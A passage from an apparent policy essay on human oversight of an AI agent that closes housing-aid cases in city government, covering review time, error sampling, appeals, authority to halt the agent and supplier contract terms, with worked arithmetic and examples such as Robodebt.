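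More disclosure may not help the people affected. Canada published an impact assessment of the software that sorts its visitor visa applications. Das, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) that applicants relied on one another's experiences on Reddit to work out how the visa system made decisions. Reddit users are not typical of all applicants, but their discussions show that publishing a document about a system is different from explaining a decision to the person who received it.

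### What to arrange before the agent starts

No trial has tested these arrangements on AI agents in city government. The support for them comes from earlier failures and the arithmetic of the housing case.

Martin needs enough time to read the evidence. If a real review takes ten minutes, he would need 833 working days for all 40,000 files. But he could review the 4,000 proposed closures in 83 days, less than the 100 he now spends approving everything. The city would keep paying some households that no longer qualify, but, as in Leila's case, a mistaken payment does less harm than a mistaken refusal. Giving Martin ten minutes for each file would also make it fairer to blame him for the errors he overlooked.

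Time helps only if Martin can see the original documents and is free to disagree. Michigan's investigators had to follow the same rules as the software, so they repeated many of its errors. In the Dutch city, quality-control staff check whether caseworkers had good reason to depart from Avola's recommendations. A participant in the study worried that caseworkers might agree with the program to avoid this scrutiny. The housing office could reduce that pressure by checking a random sample of Martin's decisions, including those where he agreed with the agent.

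A working appeal would catch some of the errors that Martin misses. Suppose half of the 800 households with wrongful closures appeal, along with a tenth of the 3,200 with correct ones. At an hour each, one official could handle these 720 appeals over the same 100 days. The official would find 400 of them justified, or 56%, a rate that should alarm anyone who sees it. The office therefore needs to count successful appeals and send the results to someone who can fix the agent. The government continued Robodebt despite repeated defeats at the tribunal.

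The city should also keep paying aid until it decides the appeal. If the aid is $500 a month and each appeal takes a month, the city would pay $160,000 to the 320 households that no longer qualify, but it would keep 400 eligible households from losing a month of rent aid. A long backlog would raise the cost, which gives the city a reason to decide appeals quickly.

Someone also needs to have the power to stop the agent and to check for errors early enough for stopping it to help. In the first week, the agent closes about 200 files, 40 of them wrongly. A random sample of 50 closures would contain about ten errors, so a careful check would almost certainly reveal the problem. A random sample of 50 from all the week's files would contain only one wrongful closure on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. If the city stopped the agent after that week, it would have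 to restore aid to 40 households instead of 800.

Stopping the agent is practical only if the city keeps staff who can review cases without it. Officials in Amsterdam and Raleigh could withdraw their systems partly because Amsterdam's was a pilot and Raleigh's handled routine IT requests. A housing office that had already dismissed its caseworkers might keep a faulty agent running because it had no other way to pay people.

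A named official who ranks above Martin and controls the budget for reviews and appeals should be responsible for these duties. This official should receive the sample results and complaint figures, and be able to stop the agent without the supplier's consent. Residents should also know who the official is. The Hurricane Katrina experiment suggested that people assign blame more sensibly when they know officials' duties, so telling residents who is responsible might spare Martin some undeserved blame.

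The owner should settle access to the companies' records before signing the contract, because once Rosa's household and 799 others have lost their aid, lawyers will advise both companies to disclose as little as possible. The contract should require the supplier to keep complete logs, give them to the city on request and announce any change of model in advance. The supplier will need matching terms from the model company.
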